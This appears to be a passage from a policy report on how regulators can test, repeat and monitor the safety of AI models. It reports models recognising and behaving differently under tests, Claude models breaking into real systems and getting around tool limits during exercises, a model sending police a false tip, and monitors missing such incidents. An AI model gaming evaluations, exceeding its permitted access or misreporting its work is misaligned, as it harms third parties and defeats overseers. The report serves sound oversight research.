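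In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model's weights tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. Each check uses five such prompts, sent three times each. A prompt that is still exactly tied gives three matching answers one time in four, so all five would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

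*API-TAIL* tests whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. It uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. An honest provider's unusual settings make all the answers a little more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The method adjusts for the general shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

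| Method | What the tester needs | Calls per check | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | 250 | Typically 77% power to detect rounded or watermarked models |
| Probabilities for one token | A service that reports them | 10 | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one 92% of the time |
| Tied prompts | Prompts with a near tie, found for 78% of 131 services | 15 | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time |
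| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | 200 | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases where a tenth of answers came from a substitute |

*API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 calls. This gap is worrying for a regulator because an older release may resemble the current one in style but have weaker safeguards.

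The older tests did worse at detecting partial substitution. In the same experiments, the researchers adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. After that adjustment, neither test had any power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 calls.

Monitoring with the newer methods suggests that unannounced changes are common. Daily checks for near ties over 23 days found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Hourly checks of token probabilities on 189 services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Almost all of these affected open models, which many companies host.

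The probability checks found no changes in 19 OpenAI services over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, this is compatible with up to 0.43 changes per service per year. The alarm was also set to ignore small changes, so the true rate could be higher.

These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. For example, Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. Harmless prompts can also miss changes that do affect safety. If a developer loosens a filter against questions about weapons, the answer to a prompt such as "x" will stay the same.

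A tester could monitor the filters with a set of borderline harmful requests, which the service blocks about half the time. Detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 50% to 30% takes about 90 calls on each date. These calls would not estimate the overall harm rate, but they would show when to measure it again. Repeating the full test of 2,316 calls every day would take about 845,000 calls a year, while 15 calls a day on tied prompts and 90 on borderline ones would take about 38,000. The threshold for an alarm has to be strict, because a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year when nothing had changed.

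### What a regulator needs to repeat

Repeating a test can mean reproducing the exact computation, getting the same finding on the same *snapshot* (a fixed, identifiable version of the model), or getting the same finding on the service as it runs today.

Repeating the computation means getting exactly the same answer from the same request. This is useful when someone disputes a particular answer, such as one that supports an existence claim. If a model gives working weapons instructions once in 100 attempts, a reviewer who tries the request once will probably get a refusal, and would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the instructions again. An exact replay would settle the dispute immediately. *DiFR* (2025) offers a less strict method that checks a service's answers against a trusted copy of the model, allowing for small numerical differences.

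*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem. It describes a system called LLM-42 that checks and corrects answers only for requests that need exact repetition, so the amount of extra computation depends on the number of those requests. A developer could therefore offer exact repetition to regulators without slowing the service for everyone else.

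Most regulatory conclusions are about rates, and for these an exact replay adds little. Getting the same answers to the same 520 requests would show that the first tester recorded them honestly, but it would give no new evidence about other requests. Repeating the finding means drawing a new sample from the same snapshot and checking that the two rates agree within sampling error. If an unchanged model has a 1% harm rate, two tests of 1,000 requests will differ by eight or more harmful answers about 9% of the time. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) likewise found that conclusions can shift when only the sampled answers change.

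A regulator who wants to restrict or clear a product in use also needs the finding to hold on the current service. If a new test of that service gives a different result, either the first result was wrong or the service has changed, and the regulator can tell which only by retesting the model snapshot used in the first test. The regulator therefore needs to be able to repeat the finding on both, but rarely needs to repeat the exact computation.

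The test on the current service should run over several days and through more than one account. A test of 2,300 calls in one afternoon measures the service as it was that afternoon, including any routing faults. If conditions vary from day to day, those calls are like prompts from a single family and provide less information than the same number of independent calls.

### Keeping an old result testable

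*Dated snapshots* are the easiest remedy, and many developers already offer them. A dated name identifies the weights the tester should expect, but it usually doesn't cover the filters or servers. Other companies that host the model may also serve a different one under the same name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Chauvin and colleagues discovered the switch when their alarm went off. Together AI had listed it in its public changelog, but software that just kept sending requests would not have detected the change.

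When a model snapshot is no longer available, full logs still let others check the scoring and statistics, but they can't show how the model would have answered a new question. For models available only over an API, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that reproducibility depends on logs, prompts and metadata. The tester should record every request and complete answer, the settings, the time, the provider and any notice of rerouting. Only the developer can record which weights, precision, system prompt and filters produced each answer. It could attach a code for the whole configuration to every answer, so that testers could see when something had changed without learning what.

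Tests can be run again on an older model if the developer has kept its weights. If someone discovers a new way past a model's safeguards, a regulator may want to know whether an older model was also vulnerable. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so storage is not the obstacle. But to measure the old product's harm rate again, the developer would also have to keep the system prompt, the filters and the software that ran them.

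Keeping the weights also does little for outsiders without *access to retired models*. Running an old model permanently for a few researchers would occupy expensive chips. A more practical rule would require the developer to restore the model for a few weeks when a regulator asks, with its original safeguards and, for questions about capability, without them. The restored model would also provide the fixed reference that non-inferiority tests need.

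Notice of changes would tell regulators when to test again, but companies are reluctant to give it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nebius, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly. Requiring notice of every server adjustment would send regulators too many trivial reports. It would be better to require notice of any change to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules, and of any other change that sets off an agreed alarm.

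The alarm is necessary because developers can't give notice of faults they don't know about, and Anthropic's 2025 faults went undetected for weeks. Developers could run the cheap checks themselves, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. Regulators could also run their own and keep their prompts secret, because a provider that knew the prompts could return stored answers to them while the rest of the service changed.

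## Whether test results predict behaviour in real use

A regulator can get the same harm rate each time it repeats a test on the same model snapshot and still learn little about how the model behaves with users. Test prompts are not a random sample of what users ask, and a model may be able to distinguish them from real requests.

### Why more prompts don't make up for the wrong ones

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to every request of one kind and to no others. Such requests make up one in 100,000 of the prompts a tester draws from, but a fifth of the requests users send. A tester who sends 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If the tester sees none, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.03%, while the rate in real use is 20%.

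Kaur uses this kind of case to show that a clean test limits the harm rate only for prompts like the tester's. Limiting the rate in real use requires a *linking assumption* about how test requests and real requests are related. For example, if no kind of request is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most w times the rate on the test. If w is 10, the 520 clean answers show only that the real rate is below 5.7%, and showing that it is below 0.57% takes about 5,200. If users send a kind of request that the test leaves out, no number of clean answers is enough.

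Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set of 400 prompts, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of pairs of prompts, first by shared words and then by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. By another measure, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from real use, so even a model that passes both has not been tested on a representative sample of prompts.

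The real queries in this comparison came from ordinary users, so a set of harmful requests should look different from them. The set might still resemble what attackers send, but the comparison doesn't test that. Checking it would require a large collection of real attacks, which Kaur could not find in public and considers more urgent than larger test sets.

Figures from OpenAI show that a test score can be a poor guide to the rate of harm in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4's results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, with its behaviour in ChatGPT after release.

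| Disallowed content | Harmful answers to challenging prompts | Harmful answers per 100,000 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |

The model produced violent content 2.5 times as often as sexual content on the test, but only an eighth as often in real use. The test rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violent content, so no single factor converts test rates into real ones. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the test rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000.

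### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test, or by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, which they call *verbalized* awareness. They can also train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to detect awareness in the model's internal activity even when the model writes nothing about it. These measures do not always agree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 37 open models, the internal signal was separate from the ability to identify a test, and that this ability depended largely on the test's format.

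Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, the model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In its reasoning, the model mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

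Other models also show evaluation awareness, and training can increase it. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives detection rates of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the slightly older Opus 4.1. Because rates depend so heavily on the test and the measure, figures from different studies can't be used to rank models.

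Evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested is mixed. OpenAI believes this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted remarks about testing into open models' reasoning and found little effect on test results. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third study, training models on documents about how tests work made them score as safer, although their reasoning never mentioned a test. Counting remarks about testing can therefore miss cases where knowledge of tests changes a model's behaviour.

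*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) measured how models' awareness of testing affects their refusals by cutting sentences about testing out of their reasoning and letting them continue. The refusal rate was 3.94 percentage points higher when a sentence about safety testing stayed in than when it was cut. Cutting a sentence about capability testing made no significant difference. The researchers warn against treating their refusal rates as clean evidence of cause and effect, partly because models often raised the idea of a test again after the cut. If a four-point shift applied to a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests in tests, the model would comply with about 5% in real use.

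Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, which is known as *steering*. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which steering cut verbalized awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) offers another explanation for results like these, which is that steering may weaken refusal directly. It also reports neurons involved in both refusal and awareness.

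### A model that passes any number of trials

Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it will pass however many trials are run. A safe model would also pass them all, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the clean result should not change an official's view of whether the model is safe.

Imperfect recognition can have nearly this effect. Suppose the model recognises 98.9% of test prompts and mistakes 5.38% of real requests for tests, as GPT-5.2 did when asked. Its harm rate is then 0.011% in tests and 0.95% in real use, 86 times as high. It has a 94% chance of completing 520 trials without a harmful answer. A tester would need about 27,200 trials, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. GPT-5.2's rates show that it can identify tests when asked, but they don't show that it behaves like this hypothetical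 model.

Running a wider variety of tests may not help. Kaur points out that if a model switches to one cautious policy whenever it suspects a test, all the results depend on whether it has that suspicion. Passing ten test suites could then provide little more evidence than passing one.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly calling its surroundings a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief may have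 served more to excuse its actions than to cause them.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% might overstate how often they would do so to a real company. A regulator therefore can't assume that models always behave more safely when they recognise a test.

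### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from real conversations can make them more representative and harder for a model to recognise as tests. In *deployment simulation*, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and an AI judge scores it. The share of responses judged harmful is the forecast for real use. After release, the developer can check the forecast by running the same judge on real traffic.

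The study tested the simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models in use between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2's rates of evaluation awareness in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The two methods could be compared in 13 cases where the real harm rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

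Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a forecast of no change from the previous model, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed most, which a regulator would most want to know about.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. If the two had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also improved the simulation and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though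 before anyone on the team had seen the real results, so the study is weaker evidence than a forecast published before release.

The method can also put an upper limit on how often unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour occur. A new kind that occurs in one response in 35,000 would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The team found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The bound holds only if their automated audit notices anything that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence for this is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common problem.

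AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and letting an untested model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the software's responses. In a test with 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, a judge asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had extra help, such as a copy of the original code.

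Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. They are much less accurate, but an outside evaluator could make them for any company's model.

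Old conversations can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new. The OpenAI sample also excluded temporary chats, business customers, API use and anyone who had not let the company train on their data. Someone planning an attack has good reason to be in one of these excluded categories. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

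### What a developer can learn after release

Once a model is public, its users' conversations provide a representative sample of real use. A developer can limit the risk with a *staged release*, in which access widens only if the first stage goes well. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to select partners. If the partners hold 100,000 conversations and the developer finds no harm in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.003%. But the bound applies only to conversations with those partners, who are probably more careful than the public. Choosing the first users at random would extend the bound to ordinary public use, but not to attackers who wait until access is easier.

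A stage also has to last long enough for someone to discover the harm. On 18 July 2026, during an internal test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A two-week stage starting on the day of the tip would have ended about eight weeks before the discovery.

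The main advantage of monitoring is its large sample size. At GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 extremist answers per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 32, giving a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. A test with 520 requests from the same traffic would have a 98% chance of finding none. But at rates this low, a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would add 10 false positives per 100,000, more than twice the true rate.

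Published rates also depend on what the developer counts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent can need hundreds of them to finish a task. If each task takes 300 completions and they are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means the behaviour would occur in about 3% of tasks.

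### How many runs were searched, and for what

Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows how much a measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about four runs per 100,000. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident involving one run. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found nothing else as serious.

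Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from situations where such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models were safer. The rate can be far higher where conditions favour the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

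In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of less serious cases. The company's models had exploited software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The examples show that such actions occur, but to calculate harm rates a regulator would need to know how many runs made each action possible and in how many it happened.

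A Korean summary of the review, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. But 1,000 runs of one task provide much more evidence about that task than about others. Before release, Anthropic had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within its permitted scope, and it had no warning of the incidents from its testing.

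### Harms that monitoring misses

As with an AI judge in a test, cases that a monitor misses raise the upper bound. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of harm, a scan that finds nothing gives no bound on that kind. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would not have caught the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated as true the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

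Harm can also occur where nobody is checking for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely.

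Privacy rules, by design, keep some conversations out of the sample. Suppose a developer may sample four-fifths of its conversations and finds five harmful answers per 100,000, but the rate in the remaining fifth is 50 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 14, nearly three times the measured one. The developer could narrow the gap by running an automated judge on the private conversations and keeping only the totals, but people would then be unable to check the judge's mistakes. Developers usually have no conversations to sample from models that people download and run themselves.

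Even perfect monitoring is a poor safeguard against harms that must not happen even once. A billion conversations without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of three per billion, which would mean about 30 in the next 10 billion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then alerts a person. A similar system in public products can prevent some harms and count near misses, which are more common than the harms.

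### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have decades of experience with harms too rare to appear in trials. After the thalidomide disaster, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to collect reports of suspected side effects, and many countries have similar systems. Reporting by doctors and patients is largely voluntary. Regulators therefore don't know how many cases go unreported, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

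The usual measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*. If a of the n reports about a drug mention a certain side effect, and c of the m reports about all other drugs mention it, the ratio is:

PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

Suppose 2% of reports about a new drug mention liver damage (40 of 2,000), compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs (2,500 of 500,000), a ratio of 4. This easily qualifies as a *signal* under a rule that Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Suzie Davis proposed in 2001. The rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

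The calculation works with voluntary reports because it doesn't need the number of people who took the drug, but without that number it can't show how common the side effect is. News coverage can cause a burst of reports about one drug, and sicker patients may receive that drug more often. A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, usually with prescription data and medical records, which show how many people took the drug.

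Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a system for reporting harms from AI, arguing that even perfectly designed policies can't prevent all of them. The public AI Incident Database collects press reports and groups them by incident. It lists 16 reports for each of two of Anthropic's hacking incidents and dates both to 30 July 2026, the day the company disclosed them. Such counts measure publicity and disclosure more than harm, and they would be hard to interpret under any legal reporting deadline.

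An AI regulator could calculate the same ratio for models, but it would first need reports that use standard categories of harm and identify the exact model snapshot. Drug regulators have a standard medical vocabulary and products that stay the same for decades. They also hear from doctors, who examine the patient and can often connect an illness to a drug, but nobody has that role when a chatbot gives bad advice. A user who misuses a model wants the harmful answer and won't report it, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. The ratio also compares each product with the others, so a fault common to all leading models would not stand out.

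Voluntary reporting is slow even in medicine. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, the three reports needed for a signal would arrive after about 50 people had been harmed.

Unlike drug makers, AI developers have a record of most of what their product did. After a confirmed report, a developer can search its logs for similar conversations, count them, and replay the request on the same model snapshot. A regulator could require the developer to do this and to publish how many conversations it searched, how many cases it found, and how often its search finds cases planted as a check.

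## How medicine's evidence rankings could be adapted

Drug regulators treat voluntary reports of side effects as weak evidence because a doctor who reports one patient's liver damage usually can't tell whether the drug caused it. Medical researchers have spent decades working out how much weight to give each kind of study. AI regulators need a similar way to weigh evidence, since benchmark scores, red-team findings, small randomized trials and monitoring data often support conflicting conclusions.

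### From case reports to systematic reviews

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published one of the first rankings of medical evidence in 1979. Most later versions put expert opinion and *case reports*, which describe single patients, at the bottom. The next level up includes *case-control studies*, which compare the past treatments of people with and without a disease, and *cohort studies*, which follow treated and untreated people over time. Both can mislead because people who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't. Randomized trials rank higher because chance decides who gets the treatment. *Systematic reviews*, which use a stated search method to gather all the studies on a question, rank highest.

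In medicine's evidence ranking, one confirmed harmful answer from an AI model counts as a case report, and an uplift trial counts as a randomized trial. Benchmarks are closest to tests on cells in a dish, and they fall outside the ranking because no people take part in them.

Drug developers also test in four phases, each exposing more people than the last.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Nearest AI equivalent |
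|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | What dose is safe enough to study further? | A pilot with about ten people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | An uplift trial the size of Active Site's |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | An uplift trial large enough to rule out a doubling |
| 4 | Thousands or more, after approval | Are there rare or delayed harms? | Monitoring after release |

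Phase 4 exists because even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000 by the rule of three.

### What US law requires of a new drug

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the FDA can approve it. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials, although in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

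*One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that two senior FDA officials announced on 18 February 2026 that this exception, one trial with confirmatory evidence, would become the default. In June the agency published the details in a non-binding draft guidance document, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Many recent drugs had already reached the market with one main trial, as BioPharma Dive points out, so the change in practice is smaller than the announcement suggests.

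Under the draft, a company can combine one sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. If the company has only early-phase evidence to add, the trial must be highly persuasive. The FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if the participants don't represent the people who will take the drug. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests the agency may now have to justify such a request.

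The value of a second trial depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drugs that reach final trials work, and a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. With one trial per drug, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the passes would be wrong. Requiring two independent trials would cut that to less than 1%. If half of the drugs worked, under 3% of passes from a single trial would be wrong. The draft therefore warns that the usual significance threshold may be too lenient when a drug is unlikely to work.

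It also notes that two identical trials can share a flaw, so two different ones may be more persuasive. Likewise, a laboratory trial and a red-team exercise that both suggest an AI model is safe are together better evidence than two runs of the same benchmark.

But a regulator can't simply copy the rule, because a trial that is too small will probably keep a drug off the market, whereas it can make an AI model look safe. To give AI developers the same incentive as drug companies to run good trials, a regulator would have to require the equivalent of a non-inferiority test for uplift, in which the developer must show that any uplift is smaller than a set margin.

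The FDA draft describes a related problem with non-inferiority trials. A new drug can match an old one because both worked or because neither did, so the draft supports this design when the old drug has shown a large and consistent effect in similar patients. An uplift trial can likewise show no difference because the task was too hard for everyone. A group given help that is known to work, such as an expert tutor, would act as a positive control.

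### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives each body of evidence one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's systematic reviews. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

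- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws such as poor randomization or many dropouts.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes differ from those that matter for the decision.
- **Imprecision:** there are too few participants or events, so the confidence interval is wide.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or sponsors have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

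Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. Researchers published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. AI developers also choose which of their tests to publish, so a regulator should ask for a list of every test they ran.

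Reviewers can raise a rating for three reasons, usually when the evidence comes from non-randomized studies. One reason is a large effect. GRADE suggests considering a one-level increase if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and a two-level increase if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, observational studies found that bicycle helmets cut the odds of a head injury by about 69%, which is hard to explain by differences between cyclists alone.

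Another is a *dose-response gradient*, in which a larger dose produces a larger effect. The last applies when the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. For example, death rates were higher in private for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones, even though the not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients. The simplified version of GRADE that Guyatt and colleagues describe keeps only large effects and dose-response gradients.

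### When a convenient measure misleads

GRADE counts a *surrogate outcome* as a form of indirectness. A surrogate is a convenient measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in the late 1980s.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison, as judged by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats.

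The researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.7. Non-fatal complications were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would not have revealed the danger either.

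Extra heartbeats did predict death, but to rely on them as a surrogate, researchers also needed evidence that suppressing them with these drugs would prevent deaths. In its draft, the FDA likewise asks for evidence that links a drug's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients' health. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, under which the FDA can require further trials to confirm the benefit.

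Biology benchmarks are surrogates for what people can do with a model. The leading models of 2025 outperformed experts on many of these benchmarks, but novices who used those models in Active Site's laboratory trial showed little or no detectable gain. The benchmarks suggested more danger than the trial found, which is the opposite of the surrogate's error in CAST.

A low benchmark score could also understate the danger, because a model could help a novice in ways that a test of written questions wouldn't measure, such as keeping them motivated or spotting a mistake in a photograph. The laboratory tasks were surrogates too. Participants made a harmless virus, and success with it doesn't show that someone could make and spread a dangerous one.

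By the FDA's standard, no biology benchmark is a validated surrogate for uplift, because there are too few randomized trials to compare with the scores. A regulator could still treat a good benchmark as reasonably likely to predict uplift. It could then let a developer release a model based on its scores, as long as the developer completes a trial by a fixed date and can tighten the safeguards if the results are bad.

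### A worked example

The following grading is illustrative and doesn't assess any real model. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is more capable than any in the Active Site trial, and claims that it does not materially help novices do harm. "Materially" needs a numerical threshold because GRADE reviewers rate their certainty about a specific claim, such as whether an effect is large enough to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to choose that claim. In this example, help is material if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete the core laboratory tasks.

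The first three rows use real evidence or a realistic result, and the last two are invented.

| Type of evidence | Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 153 novices, 2025 models | 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without | Supports it |
| Trial of computer tasks, 57 novices, 2025 models | About 17% correct with models, 5% without | Counts against it |
| Biology benchmarks, new model | Higher scores than experts | Counts against it |
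| Red team, new model | Five campaigns found no dangerous instructions | Supports it if the team was good enough |
| Monitoring of a limited release, new model | No confirmed misuse in two months | Supports it weakly |

Reviewers using GRADE rate the evidence for one outcome at a time. Only the laboratory trial measured success at laboratory tasks, so the rating for that outcome starts at high and then falls.

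| Domain | Judgement about the laboratory trial | Levels lost | Certainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Random assignment, blinded scoring, little reported AI use in the control group | 0 | High |
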